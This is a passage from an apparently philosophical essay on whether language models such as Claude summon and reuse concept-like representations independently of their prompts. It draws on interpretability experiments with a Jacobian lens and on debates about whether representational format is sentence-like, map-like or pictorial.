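| At the bridge's name in the prompt | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent |
| At a later word, after the prompt has named the bridge | Independent | Dependent | Dependent |
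| At a later word, after only the model has named the bridge | Independent | Independent | Dependent |
| Before anyone has named or described the bridge | Independent | Independent | Independent |

The third row covers much of what happens when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The model writes down an intermediate result and uses it several sentences later. Whether its activations at that later point are stimulus-independent depends entirely on whether its own text counts as a stimulus.

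If the model's own text is excluded from the stimulus, whether a feature counts as stimulus-independent can depend on who wrote the text, which is strange. A user with the right access can write the first part of the model's answer and let the model continue. If the user writes the same words the model would have written, all the activations are the same too. Yet the bridge feature would count as independent when the model wrote the words and dependent when the user did. Someone who accepts this has to say that stimulus-independence is a property of the larger system, which includes the loop from the model's output back to its input, and not of the feature or the network alone.

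Only the fourth row passes under every definition. Even there, the prompt asked for a landmark, and that request may have been enough to trigger the feature. The model has the first kind of freedom, since the bridge was absent, but it is still unclear whether it has the second.

### Why being a function of the input is not enough

On one quick argument, no language model could have the second kind. After training, a model's weights are fixed, so the same text always produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. Chance normally enters only when a program picks the next token from the model's scores. On this view, the input determines everything the model represents, and the model only reacts passively.

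The argument does not adequately justify its step from the whole input to the particular thing that might trigger a thought. Suppose two models each receive a passage about either a bridge or a cat, along with a task, which is either to correct the spelling or to suggest a landmark to visit in San Francisco. In the first model, the bridge feature is active whenever the passage is about a bridge, whatever the task. In the second, it is active whenever the task is to suggest a landmark, even if the passage is about a cat.

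Both models' activations are functions of the input, with a fixed result for each of the four combinations of passage and task. Knowing this doesn't tell a researcher which function each model computes. Only the first model's feature depends on whether a bridge is presented, while the second's becomes active when it is useful. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to change the passage and the task separately.

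A critic could reply that the second model has only exchanged one trigger for another, because it reacts to the task. This is partly right, but people also think about landmarks because someone asks them to, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept. The more important difference is that people can start thinking about a landmark without being asked, because of a memory or a plan they already had. A model without a separate memory carries only its weights from one conversation to the next, so whatever makes it think differently on two occasions has to be in the text.

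But the text can then include much of what memory and plans provide for a person, such as the earlier conversation, the goal and any notes the model has made. If all of that counts as the stimulus, the fair comparison is with everything that has ever reached the person's senses. If human brains are deterministic, a person's present thoughts are a function of their initial state and that whole history, but few people would call every human thought stimulus-dependent for that reason. If only the person's current surroundings count as the stimulus, it seems reasonable to count only the current passage, and not the rest of the text, as the stimulus for the model.

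Randomness wouldn't help a model meet Camp's condition either. If an engineer added noise to the activations so that the bridge feature occasionally became active at random, the activations would no longer be a function of the text, but the model would be no closer to thinking about bridges. Camp requires that the thinker generate its thoughts, not merely that they be uncaused.

Beck's distinction between starting and maintaining a state suggests a more useful test. To imitate closing the eyes, a researcher could let the model process a sentence about the bridge and a few sentences on other subjects, then block attention from all later tokens to the ones that mention the bridge. If the bridge feature no longer became active at later tokens where it normally would, its activity there depended on attention to the mention. If it still became active, the mention had started the state, but continued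 access to it wasn't needed to maintain the state. The model might still have simply copied the information through the tokens in between, so the researcher would also have to vary the task after the block and check whether the feature was active when the bridge was relevant and inactive otherwise.

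## Experiments on whether language models can summon and flexibly use representations

To test whether a representation depends on a stimulus, researchers need prompts that leave something out. They can ask a question with an unstated step, which mainly tests whether a model can represent what is absent. They can also tell a model to keep one subject in mind while it writes about another, which mainly tests Camp's other requirement, that present triggers must not determine what a thinker represents.

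### Unstated steps and planned rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

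The prompt didn't contain the word "Texas", but "the state containing Dallas" describes Texas. The result is therefore similar to the convergence already found across languages and pictures, and is only weak evidence that the model can represent something its prompt doesn't refer to.

The same study's work on rhyme is better evidence. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of that line, before the model began the next one, which it ended with "rabbit". With those features suppressed, it ended the line with "habit" instead. The text had not named or described a rabbit, so the model represented something absent. But the first line did mention a carrot, and a carrot plus the sound of "grab it" may be enough to trigger "rabbit". The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the model can summon a representation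 without a trigger in the text.

### Thinking about aquariums

Jack Lindsey tested whether models can control their internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence, for example about an old photograph, while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. To get a direction representing aquariums, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about them and subtracted its average activations for other subjects.

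While the models wrote the sentence, their activations extended further along this direction if the prompt told them to think about aquariums than if it told them not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. Since the word "aquariums" and the written sentence were the same in both conditions, the difference must come from the instruction. That is some evidence of the second kind of freedom, though the activation was above normal even when the models were told not to think about aquariums. The test also didn't show whether the models could use the representation for anything.

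### The Jacobian lens

In a later, larger study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for internal directions that dispose a model to say a particular word at some point, even if the model isn't about to say it. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a tool they call the Jacobian lens.

The first step is to take the activation h at layer ℓ and token t, and work out how a tiny change to each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at that token and at later ones. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian. The second step is to average the table over token positions and over a thousand texts:

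J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

The third step is to multiply J_ℓ by W_U, the matrix that the model uses to convert its final stream into a score for every token. Each row of the product is a direction in layer ℓ that belongs to one token, called its lens vector. To read an activation, the researchers compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Sorting these numbers gives a ranked list of words.

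The average is meant to separate what a representation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one text. In a question about legs, a representation of a spider makes the answer "8" more likely, but over many different texts, the word it promotes most consistently should be "spider".

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and in the final layer the first is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant". Suppose also that, on average, adding 1 to the first number in a middle layer raises both scores by 1, while adding 1 to the second number raises the "spider" score by 1 and lowers the "ant" score by 1. The lens vectors in that layer are then (1, 1) for "spider" and (1, −1) for "ant". An activation of (7, 3) in that layer has a reading of 7 + 3 = 10 for "spider" and 7 − 3 = 4 for "ant".

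To swap the two, a researcher writes the activation as a sum of lens vectors, 5 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1), and exchanges the 5 and the 2. The new activation is (7, −3), with readings of 4 for "spider" and 10 for "ant". In a real stream of thousands of numbers, the swap doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to both lens vectors.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so adding enough lens vectors together can produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that are sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a positive number. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such sum, and the rest is the remainder. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. It carried meaningful content from about a third of the way through the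 network until shortly before the output.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, each lens vector comes with a label, but the labels are limited to what a single token can name.

### Swapping what the model has in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens output just before Claude gave it as the answer. When they swapped the lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". The prompt didn't name a particular sport, so Claude was representing something absent from the prompt, although soccer may simply be the most likely answer to such a request.

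Lens vectors are bound to affect what a model says, because the researchers found them by looking for that effect. To check whether they matter more than other representations of the same thing, the researchers made a second set of concept vectors without the lens, using Lindsey's method of asking the model about each concept and subtracting an average. They split each of these vectors into a J-space component, made of 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

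They ran a similar comparison on 90 two-step questions with an unstated step. For each unstated step, such as China, they averaged the activations from prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it. The table gives the success rates. A swap succeeded in the naming task if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and in the two-step questions if the new answer was the most likely one.

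| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, the researchers scaled every change to the same size. The J-space component would normally be much smaller, since 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter of the vector's length. The figures of 59% and 5% therefore compare the two directions at equal strength, not at their usual strengths. The last row is more informative about how the model normally works. When the J-space readings were held fixed, the remainder had almost no effect, so most of the remainder's influence must have passed through the J-space.

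The two-step questions also come close to meeting the test proposed earlier for a fully shared feature, which requires a swap under several inputs and more than one question. For example, one prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a separate set of 50 such questions, swaps with other concepts chosen at random from the same category succeeded in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

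Swapping the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly.

Anthropic also published invited responses by outside experts, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads work on the interpretability of language models at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. The timing result persuaded him that Claude does take the unstated step. On some prompts in Qwen, however, swapping the step was about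 as effective as swapping the answer, so the evidence there is less clear.

An arithmetic problem gives better evidence that the model works with these representations. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced one intermediate result at a time with 63. Replacing 42 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which step it replaced, as it should if later operations use it as a number. But as with Texas, the prompt describes the intermediate results without stating them, since "4 + 17" describes 21.

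The study also repeated the rhyme experiment. After a line about a soldier marching into the night, Claude planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Replacing the planned word with "light" produced "morning light", so the representation of a word not yet written had affected the word before it.

In another test, users asked the model to think of an item from a category but not reveal it yet. The item it later named was already at or near the top of the lens's list while the model was reading the request. This result comes close to meeting Camp's first requirement, because the item was neither in the prompt nor about to be written. But the test had only seven prompts, and the same item might top the list whenever the model reads such a request, whether or not the model is keeping a choice in mind.

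### Citrus fruit and a crooked painting

To test whether Claude could summon a representation on instruction, Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first in several layers, and words such as "thinking" and "imagery" also ranked highly. When they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" ranked first in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, the lens showed only the rest of "crookedly", and the copied sentence did not mention fruit or arithmetic.

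Over many trials, the target almost never ranked first without an instruction about it. With an instruction to think about it, the target ranked first in a substantial fraction of trials, and generally more often in larger models. With an instruction to ignore it, the rate was much lower but not zero.

When told to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals, Claude often represented both subjects at the same token, but it rarely did so for a subject and a computed answer. The answer also reached the lens's top five less often when the second task was added, in 72% of trials rather than 95%. Calculation therefore seems to compete with other content for space, which would not obviously happen if Claude were only echoing the prompt.

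### Is the instruction itself a stimulus?

The instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits contains the words "citrus fruits", so the experiment may show only that words in a prompt remain active for a while. The study's control supports this objection. When a prompt mentioned the target without asking the model to do anything with it, the target still ranked first in most trials, for both categories and arithmetic. An explicit instruction to focus on the target added only a little.

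Most of the effect in these two tasks could therefore be priming, in which a word makes its own representation and related ones more active. An instruction such as "do not think about X" left the target about as active as merely mentioning X did. The focus condition alone would be weak evidence that the model was summoning a representation.

The "ignore" condition partly answers this objection. Those prompts also contained the target's name but described it as irrelevant to the task, and every model tested represented the target much less than after a bare mention. The presence of the word can't explain that difference. The models could weaken the representation when told that the target was irrelevant, even though telling them not to think about it didn't work.

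A better reply is to change the question while keeping the passage fixed. In one case, a passage stopped where the next word had to be an adjective. When Claude was asked to predict that word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" wasn't among the lens's top ten words anywhere in the passage. When Claude was instead asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" or a related word appeared near the top of the lens's list at three positions in the same passage. The question didn't contain the word "adjective", so it couldn't have primed that word directly, though the phrase "part of speech" might have primed grammatical terms in general.

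The results on line lengths are harder to explain that way. Claude tracks how many characters a line contains when deciding where to break the next one. While Claude was only continuing a passage, the lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked how long the lines were, the lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained no number, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages.

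These tests bear on Camp's second requirement but not the first, because the model could detect the adjective's place in the sentence and the length of the line in the passage itself. When the passage stayed the same, the task determined whether the model represented the property in a form it could report and reason with. This is the difference described earlier between a feature that reacts to a subject and one that becomes active when it is useful.

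Another experiment separates the effect of an instruction from the effect of a real stimulus. Claude read JavaScript code after being told to imagine that the code was Python. The lens reading for "Python" rose. The researchers also used a probe for real Python code, after removing the probe's J-space component, and its reading hardly changed. Across four such properties, the instruction typically raised the lens reading by several standard deviations and left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations.

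This is good evidence that Claude can activate one representation of a property without the stimulus that would normally activate the others. The result fits poorly with a theory like Prinz's, in which thinking about something recreates roughly the state of perceiving it, because Claude recreated the part linked to the word "Python" and little of the rest. But the instruction again named the property, so priming may have contributed.

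Experiments can also test how a model uses a primed concept. In one, Claude read a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower without naming France, and was asked to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the lens vector for France from the earlier workspace layers left Claude largely able to name France when asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. The early representation was therefore helping Claude avoid the obvious answer, whereas a simple trigger would have made that answer more likely.

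### One country, several questions

An experiment on flexible generalisation tests whether a model uses one representation to answer several questions, which earlier work on shared components did not test. It keeps the subject fixed and varies the question. Claude completed prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the same swap of France's representation for China's changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds a fourth question, about currency, and the answer changed to "Yuan". As in the toy case of the dog, one edit changed every answer, which is evidence of a single shared representation.

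France is a favourable example, because swaps worked best for countries. Gurnee and colleagues tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve swaps per question. At normal strength, 76 of the 192 swaps (40%) made the new answer the most likely one, including 42 of the 48 country swaps. Month swaps sometimes worked, animal swaps rarely did, and none of the 48 number-word swaps did. At double strength, 101 of the 192 swaps (53%) worked.

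The swaps tended to fail where the lens vector for the original word was only weakly active. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find. In either case it could still have reusable representations of numbers, but these results aren't evidence that it uses them for multiple purposes.

There is strong evidence that Claude puts its representations of countries to multiple uses. This isn't evidence about whether Claude can represent a country the prompt doesn't mention, since "France" was in every prompt. It is also only slight evidence about freedom from triggers, because the experiments never varied the prompt's subject separately from what the model had to think about.

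### Flexible and automatic uses of Spanish

Claude can write in Spanish without relying on the representation it uses to name the language. Gurnee and colleagues gave it eight passages that didn't say what language they were in. When they swapped the lens vector for Spanish with the one for French, Claude said a Spanish passage was in French. The greeting it gave also changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the famous author it named changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

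Claude therefore has at least two vehicles that carry information about the passage's language. The first is available for reports and new inferences, and the second guides its writing. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all the tasks, so only the swap could show which vehicle a task used. A claim that Claude has a concept of Spanish would have to be about the first vehicle, because the evidence of flexible use doesn't extend to the second.

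The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token, except those for words Claude was likely to say next. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, because it could rely on its own earlier text for information it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

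### Reaction, introspection and a shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, call the study a landmark but point out that the brain's workspace sustains its own activity through loops between regions. A transformer passes information forward through its layers, and so works only "in a reactive mode".

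That closely resembles Camp's complaint about passive reactors. Dehaene and Naccache mention two things that weaken it. Successive layers can carry out steps in order, as in the sum above, and a model reads its own output as it writes, which gives it a kind of loop. Neither shows that a model can start thinking about something without being asked. In every experiment here, the prompt supplied the task. The changed-question tests show that the subject of a passage doesn't determine what Claude represents, but they don't show that Claude chooses its own subjects.

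Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test of whether information outlasts its stimulus, based on experiments in which animals learn to connect two events separated by a gap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last (for example, "violin" always leads to "river"), with a varying number of unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired performance on longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps Claude connect words across a gap, but it doesn't show that the representation can persist without access to its source, because Claude could still attend to "violin".

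Claims about introspection need more caution than claims about control. In one experiment, researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the lens vector for "lightning" while Claude read the question, it reported lightning, and the method worked for most of the concepts they tried. But when they implanted nothing and began Claude's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which had already been active in the lens while Claude read the question. Claude can evidently report a word that was active earlier, but it is much less clear that it can tell an implanted thought from one prompted by the question.

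Dehaene and Naccache add that, in earlier work by the same group, a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used. It is also unclear what the words "damn" and "fail" show. After an instruction not to think about something, "damn" reached the lens's top five in 82% of trials with the finished model, compared with 30% before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but acknowledge that the instruction alone may have caused it. None of this counts directly against stimulus-independence, since Camp doesn't require a thinker to reflect on its own thoughts.

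In another commentary in the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues question whether the J-space is a single system. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning, but point out that a method that looks for directions with a wide influence on later words will find them even if they work in unrelated ways. A few attention heads seem to specialise in moving J-space content between tokens. Disabling them cut reports of implanted concepts from 54% to 9%, but changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions. Butlin and colleagues regard this as suggestive but inconclusive. Whether the J-space is a single system may not matter much for the question about concepts, because someone's concepts of Spain and of seven could be equally usable even if different mechanisms made them so.

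### A network with a separate concept module

Nobody designed Claude to have a J-space, and its lens vectors share the residual stream with everything else. By contrast, *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, which was designed with a separate module for concepts. This module forms a short list of numbers for each concept, and a second module makes judgements about images. The concept's numbers control which signals pass through the second module, so the network can judge the same image differently depending on which concept is in use.

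This design makes the concept independent of the picture, because a researcher can supply the numbers for "cat" along with a photo of a dog. That builds in part of Camp's second requirement. But the numbers are then another input, and if a researcher always chooses them, the network does less to generate its own thoughts than Claude does when it works out that it needs a line's length. A separate module makes the concept easier to identify but doesn't determine what activates it.

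### What the lens leaves out

The lens detects what a model is disposed to say, so it would probably miss any representation in Claude that doesn't correspond to words, such as one like the hummingbird's estimate of distant nectar. Camp doesn't make language a condition of having concepts, so a lack of J-space content would not show that Claude lacks concepts.

The lens lacks vectors even for many words, because it has one vector per token and many words consist of several tokens. It detected the idea of blackmail only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that derives a direction for a whole word from texts in which that word would come next. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, while swapping the vectors for the first tokens of their names could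 not. The extension is less reliable in other ways, and sometimes shows the answer too early instead of the steps leading to it.

The lens also makes it easy to overcount representations of absent things. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens ranked "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" highly. None of these words had appeared in the text, but their high ranking is weak evidence that Claude was thinking about submarines. For an active representation of something absent to count as more than an association, the model also has to use it, as the researchers' swaps showed it did with "spider" and "fight".

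Another limitation is that a ranked list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which word plays which role, just as simply adding the directions for dog, cat and biting doesn't show which animal bites the other. Gurnee and colleagues call this view of the J-space a "bag of concepts". The arithmetic example does provide some evidence of roles, since 63 had different effects in different steps.

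## What redeployability can show about representational format

A list of the features active in a network doesn't show how the network combines them. The features "dog", "bites" and "man" might be organised like the words of a sentence, like the markers on a map, or not at all. Many philosophers expect concepts to have a sentence-like format, so if reuse were good evidence of that format, it would also be indirect evidence of concepts.

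### Pictures, maps, sentences and vectors

Not every part of a representation represents something. In "the dog bit the man", "the man" represents something, but "dog bit the" doesn't. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, uses this kind of example to explain that a representation's format depends on which parts carry content and on what combining them adds.

Each part of a picture represents several things at once. In a photo of a pink square, the same region shows the object, its colour and its shape, so you can't delete the shape and keep the rest. But you can delete "square" from the sentence "That is a pink square object" and leave the other words unchanged. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that much of thought has a language-like format, and they treat separable parts as one mark of it.

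A map has separable markers, but the spatial relation between them has a fixed meaning. Adding a town to the map settles its distance from every other town, and those distances can't also represent which towns trade with each other. Shea makes a similar point about a list of students ordered by test score. The order can represent that Aisha did better than Milly, but it can't also represent that Aisha loves Milly. A sentence can represent either, because its way of combining words isn't tied to one relation.

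Shea compares activation vectors to two searchlight beams that cross. The light adds up where they meet, but each beam continues towards its own target. He describes an experiment in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots. One pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex represented both colour and motion, along independent dimensions, and the monkeys used whichever dimension the task required. But the pattern did not combine the two into a single claim, because "mostly red" and "mostly leftward" can each be right or wrong separately.

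The system must also link each colour to the right shape to distinguish a blue circle next to a green triangle from a green circle next to a blue triangle. Researchers call this binding. The table compares the four formats on a similar problem, telling "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

| Format | Parts | What combining the parts represents | Can it tell the two apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Regions that each show several properties | A scene, through the arrangement of the regions | Yes |
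| Map | Markers | One fixed kind of relation, such as distance | Only with an added symbol for biting |
| Sentence | Words | Any relation the vocabulary can name | Yes |
| Plain sum of vectors | Directions | That the things are all present | No |

Real systems can have one property of sentences without the others, so a neural network could too. Rats navigate partly with place cells, each of which is active at a particular location. When a rat plans a route, activity passing from one place cell to another represents that the two places are close together. The cells' contributions combine into a claim about the world, as words do, but closeness is the only relation they can express in this way.

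### Who bit whom

"Dog bites man" has predicate-argument structure. The predicate "bites" applies to two arguments, "dog" and "man", and the result is true or false. Quilty-Dunn distinguishes between a representation's content having this structure and its format having it. A photo can show a dog biting a man without having one part for the dog and another for the biting. A single unit in a network could even represent that John smokes, though the unit has no parts.

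A language-like format also needs role-filler independence. The network has to use the same representation of the biter role whoever fills it, and the same representation of "dog" whether the dog bites or gets bitten.

A plain sum of feature vectors fails this test because addition ignores order. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (2, 1) and the vector for "man" is (−1, 2). The two vectors add up to (1, 3) in both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and the vector for "bites" adds the same amount to each.

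McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, work with a solution that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, the tensor product representation. It gives the roles vectors of their own, here (1, 0) for the biter and (0, 1) for the bitten. Multiplying every number in a filler by every number in its role gives (2, 1, 0, 0) for the dog as biter and (0, 0, 2, 1) for the dog as bitten. Adding up the pairs then gives different results for the two sentences:

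- dog bites man: (2, 1, −1, 2)
- man bites dog: (−1, 2, 2, 1)

In this simple case the first two numbers are a slot for the biter and the last two are a slot for the bitten. The general formula that McCoy and colleagues use is

W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i is a filler, r_i is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b are a fixed matrix and offset. W can mix the numbers so thoroughly that none of them belongs to one role, but a later layer can often undo the mixing and recover the filler of each role.

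The example also shows why convergence is such weak evidence about format. The direction (2, 1, 2, 1) has a reading of 5 on both sentences and 0 on "man bites man". The direction (2, 1) would have the same readings in a network that had only the plain sum. A researcher who found either direction would report an excellent dog feature, but its readings would not show whether the network kept track of who bit whom.

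A network could also distinguish the sentences by having one direction for dogs that bite and an unrelated direction for dogs that get bitten. For 1,000 nouns and two roles, that takes 2,000 directions, whereas the tensor product builds its combinations from only 1,002 vectors. Such a network would have roles without role-filler independence, so knowing how it represented biting dogs would not help predict how it represented bitten ones, a difference researchers can test for.

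Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum deny that tensor products have full role-filler independence, because the original vectors aren't separate elements of the result. McCoy and colleagues reply in effect that a simple linear procedure can recover the fillers, and can do so exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent. The dispute is about whether a part must be present as a separate state or only be recoverable. Recoverability is the weaker condition, and it affects what a network does only if later layers use it.

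### What a hammer's name does for its sound

The best-developed argument from reuse to format comes from research on how people keep track of objects. Quilty-Dunn reports that seeing the word "hammer" on an object helps people recognise the look of a hammer there, and that seeing a picture of a hammer helps them recognise its sound coming from the object's location. These results resemble those for "apple" and "bread".

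Gordon and Irwin's findings suggest that this is not mere association. They found that the word "hammer" does bring nails to mind, but it doesn't make "nail" easier to recognise on the object that carried the word than on the other one. The benefit tied to the object is limited to things that belong to the category of hammers.

Other evidence suggests that the record of an object has separate parts. People can keep tracking an object when its visible features change, and they can forget its colour while remembering its orientation, or the reverse. This selective forgetting is hard to explain if the record is like a picture, because the same region of a picture carries both colour and orientation. An object's category also affects how people use its other features. A change of colour disrupts tracking of a banana, which is normally yellow, but not of a bucket, which can be any colour.

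Quilty-Dunn's argument can be set out in steps:

1. The record of an object contains information that serves a word, a picture and a sound alike.
2. Association doesn't explain this, because associated items get no benefit at that object.
3. The record can lose one feature and keep another, and can keep track of the object when its features change.
4. The best explanation is that the record has one part that picks out the object and other parts for its properties, including its category.
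5. The parts combine so that the record is accurate only if that object has those properties, which is predicate-argument structure.

Only the first step of the argument is about convergence. The conclusion about format also depends on a control for association, evidence of separate parts, and the link to a particular object. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a rival that explained all the results equally well would defeat it.

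Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum offer a more general way to argue from reuse to format. They list six properties of language-like formats: separate parts, role-filler independence, predicate-argument structure, logical operators such as "not", use in inference, and abstract content that leaves out sensory detail. They argue that these properties tend to occur together, so finding some makes the rest more likely. A feature that responds to a word, a picture and a sound would be evidence of abstract content. But their evidence that the properties cluster comes from human and animal minds. Training puts different pressures on a network, so one property may be a less reliable sign of the others there.

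A researcher could run a version of the hammer experiment on a network. She might tell it that a red box holds a hammer and a blue box holds a loaf, then ask what sound the thing in the red box makes, which of several pictures shows it, and what it is called in German. Replacing "hammer" with "bell" in the network's record of the red box should change all three answers but no answers about the blue box.

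To control for association, one could measure how likely the network is to accept that each box holds a nail. If "hammer" makes "nail" more active in general, the probability may go up for both boxes, but it should not go up more for the red box. Experiments that only check whether a feature is active for both a word and a picture omit this comparison, so they can't show whether the network attributes a property to a particular thing.

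### Rival explanations of a shared feature

The philosopher Ned Block holds that perception has categories of its own that are not concepts. His main example is colour. Infants group shades into categories such as red and blue at an age when they seem unable to use those categories in thought. Block also thinks perception has a picture-like format, so on his view a category can recur across a huge range of stimuli without having a word-like format.

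The hammer results are harder for Block to explain, because a printed word and the sound of hammering have no perceptible quality in common. He could reply that the record of the object belongs to working memory rather than perception. That would save his claim about perception but would not affect Quilty-Dunn's claim about the format of the record.

In an experiment, Kibbe and Leslie hid two objects from six-month-old infants and sometimes changed the one they had hidden first. The infants did not notice when one ball replaced another with a different pattern and colour, but they did notice when a ball replaced a model of a human head. Quilty-Dunn takes this as evidence that a concept such as *human* can serve as a predicate in an infant's record of an object. Block could say that the infants remembered a perceptual category. On either reading, the infants remembered the category but not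 the surface detail. This counts against a purely pictorial record, because a picture of a ball has to show some pattern and colour.

Quilty-Dunn also mentions that bumblebees can recognise objects across the senses. Sight and touch both provide information about shape, so a common code for shape would be enough, even one without predicates. Cross-modal recognition is therefore better evidence of an abstract format when the two inputs have nothing perceptible in common, as with the word "hammer" and the sound a hammer makes.

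In neural networks, the most important rival explanation for shared features is economy. Training may favour a shared feature simply because it needs fewer connections, whatever the representational format. Economy predicts convergence on shared features almost as strongly as a sentence-like format does.

A worked example shows how much this matters. The numbers are purely illustrative, not estimates for any real network. Suppose the probability that a network has a sentence-like format is 0.3 before any test. Suppose also that a shared feature for a word and a picture would turn up with probability 0.9 if it has that format and 0.6 if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, finding the shared feature raises the probability to

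(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The finding is weak evidence because the rivals also predict it. Suppose the network also passes a test in which the dog and the man exchange roles, and that the probability of passing is 0.8 with a sentence-like format and 0.2 without one. The probability that the network has such a format then rises from 0.39 to about 0.72. The second test has more effect because its likelihood ratio is 4, compared with 1.5 for the shared feature, even though a network with the right format is less likely to pass the test than to have the shared feature.

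### Content-specific and general computation

Even if researchers knew a representation's format, they would still have to find out what the network does with it. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes computational steps that are content-specific from those that are not. He calls a step faithful to content if, for example, its output is likely to be true when its inputs are. The step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of what those particular representations are about.

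Someone might go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks". This step works because dogs bark, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about a parrot. Someone might instead reason that all sparrows fly and Abe is a sparrow, so Abe flies. This inference is non-content-specific, because the same pattern works for robins and aeroplanes. In his later book, Shea accepts that it still depends on logical words, since it fails if "some" replaces "all".

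A shared feature may support only content-specific steps. In the toy network with one dog feature, the links to "woof", "four" and "puppy" are separately learned facts about dogs. Separately learned facts about each country could also explain the experiment in which swapping France for China changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help in working out the capital of China. Claude may also have a general procedure for selecting the fact needed to answer a question, though the swaps did not isolate one.

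Arithmetic lies somewhere in between. When researchers replaced 42 with 63 in the middle of a sum, Claude added 7 to the new number and moved towards 70. This step works for many numbers, so it is more general than a fact about one country. But Shea points out that it is faithful only because the representations stand for quantities, so it would make no sense for representations of countries.

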